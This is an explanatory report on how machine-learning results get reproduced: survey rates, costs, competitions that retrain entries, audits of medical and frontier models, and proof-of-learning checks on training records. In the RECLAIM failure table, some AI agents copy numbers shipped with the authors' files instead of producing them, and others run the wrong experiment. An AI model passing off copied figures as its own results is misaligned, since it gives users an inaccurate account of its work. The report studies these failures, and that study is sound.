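A task counted as fully reproduced only if it scored above 90%. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and Fable 5.1 averaged 58%. Agents typically built most of the model and ran most of the calculations, but their results did not support the paper's conclusion. In one antenna task, GPT-6 Astra worked for almost three hours and wrote a key dimension into its settings file, but left it out of the structure it simulated.

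Human experts had worked through a reference solution for every task and confirmed that it fitted within the allowed resources, so all 80 tasks that GPT-6 Astra missed were feasible. Between them, the ten set-ups fully reproduced 23 tasks, ten more than the best one did alone, so trying several different agents is worthwhile.

With a checker like this, a failure hardly counts against a paper. Suppose an agent fully reproduces 14% of sound claims and never passes an unsound one. A reader who starts out 70% confident in a claim should drop only to about 67% after the agent fails:

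(0.7 × 0.86) / (0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 67%

An agent that reruns working code would be a much more reliable checker than that, and an agent's reliability on ordinary machine-learning papers is probably somewhere in between. Anyone who quotes an agent's failure rate as evidence about papers needs to measure that reliability by testing the same agent on some papers that people have already reproduced.

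### What a check costs

Salunkhe and colleagues spent $4,835 on the 396 RECLAIM runs that started, or about $12 per run and $66 per confirmed reproduction. According to 机器之心, SAI estimates that the median cost of rerunning an ICML oral in full would be about $8,900. The estimate was over $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive one.

Most of the cost difference comes from what each figure covers. RECLAIM tested one cheap experiment per paper and excluded any that needed more than 96 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. At its assumed rate of $2 an hour, this limited computing costs to $192 per paper. SAI estimated what every experiment in a paper would cost at Google Cloud's public rates, not what the audit itself cost.

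RECLAIM's figure is also low because the agents stopped early. On the papers with the largest budgets, they used 6% of the available computing time, and one run in 48 succeeded. Reproducing such a paper probably takes much closer to the full budget.

The cost of checking one claim is the cost of running the chosen experiment once, multiplied by the number of seeds, and doubled if the baseline also needs retraining. That can be a few dollars or a few hundred. Open Reproductions participants had $20 of credit, enough for about ten H100 hours at RECLAIM's price, which helps explain why so many of their tests were small.

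Reproducing a result also takes human time. In Gundersen and colleagues' survey, 12 of the 22 papers still had experiments left to run when the 40-hour allowance ran out. Two of those 12 had released code.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line up Raff's 63.5%, RECLAIM's 27% and SAI's 8% and conclude that machine learning is getting less reproducible. The pass rules alone are enough to rule that out. Nearly every survey reports enough to calculate both a lenient and a strict rate from the same attempts:

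| Survey | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gundersen and colleagues, code and data | some experiments match: 86% | all completed experiments match: 71% |
| Gundersen and colleagues, data only | some experiments match: 33% | all completed experiments match: 7% |
| RECLAIM, DeepSeek retraining | partial result or better: 67% | target reached: 27% |
| SAI, 105 papers | over 40% of claims: 32% | over 80% of claims: 8% |
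| Open Reproductions | at least one claim: 51% | every claim: 12% |

The strict rule cuts the rate by more than half in four of the five rows. A survey's rank would depend mostly on which column its authors reported in the abstract.

The samples differ just as much. Gundersen and colleagues studied famous papers, which others had already found worth building on. SAI used the papers that reviewers liked best, while Open Reproductions used whatever volunteers chose. RECLAIM excluded expensive experiments, so its rate doesn't cover the papers hardest for outsiders to check.

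The checkers also differed. Raff had years of practice and could email the authors but not look at their code, while SAI's system had the code but no way to ask questions. A fair comparison over time would need the same checkers to apply one rule to random samples of papers from different years, and none of these surveys did that.

Some widely quoted figures do not measure reproduction. The 99.2% in the title of 程's article is the share of AI papers in which a system based on GPT-5 flagged at least one objective error. Of the flagged errors, 54% involved mathematics or formulas, and a mistake in a printed equation may not affect whether anyone can reproduce the paper's score.

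### Not attempted, failed or contradicted

A paper may not have passed a check because nobody tested it, because the test went wrong, or because its claim is false. Survey rates often combine these cases, and they can change a great deal depending on how untested papers are counted. Gundersen and colleagues reproduced 11 papers at least in part, which is 37% of the 30 they selected, 50% of the 22 they started and 65% of the 17 for which they got any result.

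Leaving out untested papers makes for a fairer test of the claims, but it also means that an author who shares everything risks a bad score that they could have avoided by sharing nothing. SAI did not complete runs for 63 of the 168 orals, and it did not audit most papers without public code. It would be better to publish the number of untested papers next to the success rate.

RECLAIM gives the clearest picture of what a failed attempt consists of, because Salunkhe and colleagues labelled nearly all of the 400 runs:

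| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never started an experiment | 13 |
| The software would not install, or the run failed before producing a number | 55 |
| The agent ran the wrong experiment or measured the wrong model or file | 84 |
| The agent copied a number that came with the authors' files | 9 |
| The agent rewrote the method but did not check it against the paper | 63 |
| The agent ran the right experiment and missed the target | 76 |
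| The agent reproduced the result | 72 |
| No label | 28 |

A run was a clear test of a paper's claim only if the agent reproduced the result, or faithfully ran the right experiment and missed the target. The agents reached the target in 49% of these 148 runs, compared with 18% of all runs. The 49% is slightly too high, because a careless reimplementation that happened to hit the target could count as a success, while one that missed was left out of the 148. Most of the roughly 327 unsuccessful runs are evidence about the agents and the released files, not about whether the papers are right.

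Even the 76 faithful attempts that missed the published result are not enough to contradict it, because each was a single run and the random seed or the hardware could explain some of the misses.

Some contradictions are obvious without any retraining. One oral paper in SAI's audit claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of the base model's weights, but in the released model the figure was 6.31%, about eight times as many. Luck and hardware cannot explain the gap, because anyone can count the weights, although the authors could have uploaded the wrong model. Another paper included a table of scores from a judge model, but SAI found that the released code contained neither the judge model nor any script that could have produced the scores. The table is therefore unsupported, though the scores are not necessarily wrong.

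Open Reproductions also found real errors. Abid's confirmed cases include a flawed theorem about robustness and a program that minimised a different quantity from the one in the paper's theory. In a third case, padding tokens, the filler that brings texts to equal length, had distorted the evaluation. Reviewers rejected other apparent falsifications, which is a good reason not to read the 23% of papers with "falsified or contested" claims as the share that are wrong. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification and wrote to authors about their findings. Several confirmed the problems and began correcting their papers.

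## Where retraining is required, and what replaces it when it is impossible

The surveys tested papers after publication, and the papers that failed remained published. A few competitions and benchmarks, however, require new or repeated training runs before accepting a result.

### Organisers who train the entries themselves

In the 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge, a NeurIPS competition, contestants had 24 hours on one graphics processor to fine-tune a language model that anyone could download. *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers checked the entries. In the first round, teams submitted their weights, and the organisers re-scored them. The ten best teams in each of two hardware tracks then had to submit their training code. One of the organisers ran all of it, including the code that selected the training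 data, to check whether it reproduced the results and whether anyone had cheated. Winners also had to publish their model, code and data, according to *Birbal* (2024), a paper by one of the winning teams.

The computing was cheap, since 20 runs of the full 24 hours would cost about $320 at the rental prices that Saroufim and colleagues quote. Getting the code to work was harder. More than half of the entries failed to build, mostly because contestants had not specified exact library versions, and some relied on files that existed only on the contestant's machine, so the organisers had to repair entries by hand.

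Retraining could not have exposed the contest's other big problem, which was that scores on the published tasks barely correlated with scores on the tasks the organisers kept secret until entries closed (0.18 in one track and −0.08 in the other). The secret tasks made up two-thirds of the final score. Saroufim and colleagues suspect that teams had tuned their models to the published tasks, although the secret ones may simply have measured different skills. A model tuned to the published tasks gets the same score when it is retrained.

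Entrants in AlgoPerf, a benchmark for optimizers and other training algorithms, submit code rather than scores, and the organisers train every entry on the same hardware. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, argues that researchers otherwise rely on peer review to enforce fair comparisons and end up with baselines that are much too weak.

For the first competition, Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, carried out 4,270 training runs. These took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight processors each, or more than five years on one such machine. An entry in the track that allowed tuning needed 350 runs: 14 tasks, five seeds per task and five settings per seed. Scoring used the median over the five seeds, so an entry had to reach the target with at least three of them. When training a ResNet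 on ImageNet, one entry reached the target reliably. Two others and the organisers' baseline reached it with at least one seed and narrowly missed with the rest, so all four would have passed if one successful run had been enough.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a later round with 13 entries and nine tasks, in which each entry had to use one set of settings throughout. A variant called Schedule-Free AdamW came first. The runner-up was nominally a newer optimizer, AdEMAMix, but its settings made it practically identical to ordinary AdamW. A well-tuned version of the usual baseline therefore beat Muon and most of the other newcomers, which supports the complaint about weak baselines. But the ranking depends on the targets. When the organisers made every target 12% easier, Muon rose from sixth place to first.

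### Rivals who inspect each other's runs

MLPerf Training measures how fast a computer system can train a given model to a given quality. Entrants train the model themselves, on their own machines. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes the original safeguards, which include open code, so that other people can replicate the results, and rules to keep each entry equivalent to a reference program.

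To reduce the effect of luck, MLPerf entrants repeat each measurement, drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. That still leaves an uncertainty of roughly 2.5% for image tasks and 5% for others. If a run reaches the target in fewer passes through the data than the reference program needs with the same settings, MLPerf adjusts its official time to the expected number of passes, so a lucky seed gives little advantage.

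Competitors also examine one another's code and logs. MLPerf's submission rules require every entrant to review at least one other entry. An objection must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. A committee made up largely of entrants then decides, by vote if necessary, and members may vote on their own company's entry. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they could also tolerate a practice that suits them all.

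The code must be sufficient to reproduce the result, but for experimental systems it can depend on a private program that is identified only by a checksum and that outsiders cannot run. Other entries are much easier to repeat. For example, AMD publishes step-by-step instructions and a software container for its entry in version 6.0. A retrainer still needs to read the instructions carefully. They give the target for one language task as a ROUGE-2 score of 0.925, while MLCommons' list for version 5.0 gives 0.925 as a cross-entropy loss. A ROUGE-2 score measures overlap with a reference summary and should rise during training, whereas a loss should fall.

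### The NanoGPT speedrun and its rule for records

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest on GitHub to train a language model in the least time. Contestants use eight H100 processors and must reach a loss of 3.28 or lower on a fixed sample of web text (*Modded-NanoGPT*, the project page). The starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes. Two years later, djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, reported a record of 81.2 seconds.

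Contestants can redesign the network, the optimizer and almost everything else, but not the training or validation text. In January 2025 someone beat the record at the time by dividing the text into different tokens, finishing in 2.77 minutes, but the run did not count.

A recipe that is slightly too fast will still reach 3.28 with a lucky seed. A record therefore needs enough runs to show, with p below 0.01, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. Another track of the contest fixes everything except the optimizer and its settings, and counts training steps instead of seconds. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) gives the rule as

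(3.28 − L) × √n ≥ 0.004

where L is the average loss over n seeds. Losses vary between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.0013, so 0.004 is roughly three standard deviations and corresponds to p ≈ 0.001. A contestant with one run has to reach 3.276, while one with four runs needs an average of 3.278 and one with sixteen needs 3.279. Prime Intellect, an AI company whose agents have competed in this track, says the rule is there to prevent "seed hacking". It can do so only if contestants submit all their runs, because anyone who quietly drops the bad ones can still pass.

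The organisers learned in 2025 that skipping the test is risky. They had waived it for changes that only made the software run faster, since these should not affect the loss. The holder of the 24th record ran the test anyway and found that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, averaged 3.281, which was 0.001 too high. That excess is smaller than the usual difference between two seeds, so nobody could have seen it in a single run. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, thinks he caused the problem by changing some constants while re-timing an earlier record with a new software library. He let all four records stand.

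Other contests have similar rules. In the contest described in *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), the organisers rerun each record several times and publish the median. They ran one record 31 times, and it took an average of 2.28 minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.52 minutes. In OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, a record requires an improvement of at least 0.005 nats and p below 0.01, according to *record submissions*, a guide for entrants.

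A speedrun record is good evidence that a complete training recipe works, but weak evidence for any one part of it. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues point out that contestants can change the network and the optimizer together, and that results from such short runs may be misleading about longer ones.

### What conferences ask for

A paper can appear at NeurIPS without anyone having retrained its model. Authors complete a checklist that covers data, code, settings and error bars. Under the guidance, they do not have to release code, but they must offer a reasonable way for others to reproduce or verify the main results, which for a closed model might be limited access for registered users. Reviewers consider the checklist answers, but nobody is required to reproduce or verify the results.

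Volunteers can try to reproduce published results through the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau launched at the ICLR conference in 2018. At first, participants, many of them students, picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. In 2026 the challenge became an official track of another conference, NeurIPS. The NeurIPS announcement, *MLRC 2026*, says that careful failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations. Each submitted paper must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

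Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists sixteen accepted papers, due to be presented in Sydney on 10 December 2026. They include two studies of the same paper on interpreting neural networks and two of the same fairness method. A second study can show whether the first team's result was a fluke, but this overlap means the track covers even fewer original papers. The best-paper award went to the AuditOwl study by Iversen and colleagues, which compared papers with their code and did not retrain the models. NeurIPS accepts thousands of papers a year, so most authors have little reason to expect anyone in the track to check theirs.

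### Google's breast-cancer model

Outsiders often cannot retrain a medical model because the patients' data are private. In January 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their model read screening mammograms more accurately than the original radiologists had. It reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points and false negatives by 9.4 on American images, and by 1.2 and 2.7 points on British images. Google did not release the training code, which depended heavily on its internal systems. The American images came from a hospital network under a licence that kept them private, but researchers could apply for access to the British database.

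Haibe-Kains and colleagues, including Pineau, objected in *Nature* that October. They argued in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* that the missing code and settings undermined the study's scientific value, because a written description of such a system leaves out too many choices that affect its results. They accepted that patients' images may have to stay private, but did not think this justified withholding the code. They also wanted Google to share the weights, and noted that techniques exist to stop a model from revealing details about the patients it was trained on.

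McKinney and colleagues replied that their largest data source was open to researchers who applied, and they published an addendum with more technical detail. They were unwilling to release the model freely, partly because medical software is regulated and uncontrolled use could put patients at risk.

The addendum and the British database were a real improvement because they made a partial reimplementation possible. But outsiders still couldn't repeat the American half of the study, which showed the larger gains, because they didn't have the images. They also needed the weights to test the model on a hospital's own patients. Safety is a good reason not to put a medical model on the internet, but a weak reason to keep it from an independent tester who would never use it to treat anyone. Google could also have published the model's answers alongside the correct ones, without identifying patients,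 so that others could at least recompute the error rates.

Retraining is sometimes possible even when the images are private. In the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, whose results came out in 2020, teams sent their programs to the organisers, who ran the training on American mammograms that no team could download. The same arrangement would let an outsider retrain a published model without seeing any patient's images.

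### Substitutes, and what each one checks

With the largest language models, the training data are usually secret and the computing would cost far more than an outsider could pay. Several weaker checks are still possible:

| Check | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent re-scoring | the model gets the reported score | training data, lucky seeds, baseline |
| Hidden test set | the score does not depend on having seen the questions | how the model was trained |
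| Retraining at a smaller scale | the method works at sizes outsiders can afford | whether the gain lasts at full size |
| Access for a trusted auditor | data, logs and number of runs match the paper | the public has to trust the auditor |
| Rerunning segments of training | the weights came from the recorded data and recipe | lucky seeds, baseline |

Re-scoring a commercial model usually means sending the test questions to the company's online service, so a hidden test set stays hidden only if the company does not keep the questions for later training. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 index in which no major developer adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

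Retraining at a smaller scale can test a claim about a trend across model sizes. Two influential studies, from OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022, reached different conclusions about how large a language model should be for a given computing budget. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's result using models with fewer than a billion weights. They then corrected three details of the procedure, including a learning-rate warm-up that was too long for small models, and got close agreement with DeepMind. Smaller-scale retraining can't test a claim about an ability that appears only in very large models.

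An auditor inside the company could search the training data for test questions or count how many runs the team made before reporting the best, which re-scoring doesn't allow. In practice, auditors rarely get that much access. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 an example of unusually cooperative disclosure. The UK AI Security Institute and others published independent evaluations, but parts of Anthropic's risk report remained redacted, and outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims.

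### Rerunning segments of a training run

An auditor who has the data can check a training run without repeating all of it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to do this in *Proof-of-Learning*. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records which examples and settings were used between them. The auditor picks some of the segments between checkpoints, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the recorded steps and measures how far the resulting weights are from the next saved checkpoint. If the distance is below a set tolerance, the segment passes.

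Suppose the developer of ResNet-20 saved a checkpoint every 500 steps. The 64,000 steps would make 128 segments, and the checkpoints would take up about 140 megabytes. A verifier could rerun ten segments, chosen at random, with 8% of the original computation. If half the record is invented, the verifier will miss the fraud less than once in a thousand times. But if the developer secretly trained on test images in only three segments, the verifier will miss it 78% of the time. Jia and colleagues had the verifier pick the segments in which the weights changed most, because someone who has stolen a finished model and invented a training history for it probably has to include a large change somewhere.

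The method needs a tolerance, which a forger can exploit, because different processors round differently. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that a forger can make up intermediate checkpoints, then alter training examples slightly until a training step seems to lead from one checkpoint to the next. This takes much less computation than real training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023) reported in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that the earlier attacks were either impossible to reproduce or worked only against weakened versions of the check. They then found attacks that did reproduce and needed less computation. They concluded that nobody can design a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

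A later paper, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), makes training records harder to forge. Its method requires the developer to commit to the random seed in advance, which removes much of the freedom to fabricate a training history. It also uses the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. If a checkpoint does no better on the examples listed as most recent, the record is suspect. These checks caught all the attacks published by then.

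*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method for removing the need for a tolerance. The developer calculates with extra digits, rounds the intermediate results and records the direction of rounding wherever another processor might have rounded the other way. The verifier follows those records when rounding. Using this method, three types of NVIDIA processor produced exactly the same weights for a 50-layer ResNet and for a language model with 117 million weights. If the final weights still differ, the developer and verifier compare checkpoints halfway through training, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on until they find the step where the difference began. For 64,000 steps, this takes about 16 comparisons.

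All these methods depend on records made during the original training, so they can't verify an old result that lacks those records. They can confirm where a model came from, which is often the most important question about a secret model. But like any exact repeat, they can't show whether the method would usually beat its baseline.

### A proposal for AI safety claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues are most concerned about claims that companies use to justify releasing a model. Their paper, from May 2026, asks NeurIPS to set reproducibility standards for "frontier AI safety claims". These are published statements that a highly capable general-purpose model is safe enough, has adequate safeguards or falls below some threshold of danger. An ordinary benchmark score would not count unless the authors used it to argue for something like release. Authors would list each safety claim in their paper,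 state exactly which version of the model they had tested and under what conditions, and assign the claim to one of three tiers:

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | release adds no material risk | test questions, code, scoring rules and model version, enough to rerun the test | full empirical support |
| 2. Controlled | public release is risky, but confidential review is possible | private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary | strong but qualified support |
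| 3. Restricted | even confidential review is impossible | a public explanation of why | context only, not a case for release |

Most of this amounts to re-scoring under better conditions. Retraining matters only for claims about a training method, such as the claim that a certain kind of safety training cut harmful answers by 80%. For these, Vishwarupe and colleagues want to see the training settings and the original model, but they wouldn't require anyone to repeat the training.

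The plan would start with five extra checklist questions. In the second year, a confidential panel of five to seven people would review at most five papers, which would take an estimated 200 to 300 hours of work. Public labels and penalties would follow in the third year, and authors who claimed the second tier in bad faith could have their papers rejected without review.

The paper answers five objections. One is that the details of some tests, such as those that check whether a model can help with biological weapons, are too dangerous to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that a small panel can examine them in confidence, as ethics boards do with patients' records, and that authors who can't allow even this should make a weaker claim. A second objection is that a panel could leak secrets or be influenced by the companies it reviews. They would exclude people with recent ties to those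 companies and log all access, though they admit that there are few qualified reviewers. A third objection is that models behave differently in real use than in tests. They reply that stating the test conditions at least makes the uncertainty traceable.

The other two objections are harder to answer. AI companies do not need NeurIPS to influence governments, and stricter rules might drive them to publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that a company's failure to meet even the second tier is informative. But their main example, Claude Mythos Preview, counts against them, because Anthropic made its safety case in its own reports, which a conference rule would not cover. The checklist questions still seem worth adopting, because they would take most authors a few minutes and would apply to academic papers on safety whatever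 the companies did. The confidential panel is riskier, since it would be expensive to set up and might have very few papers to review.
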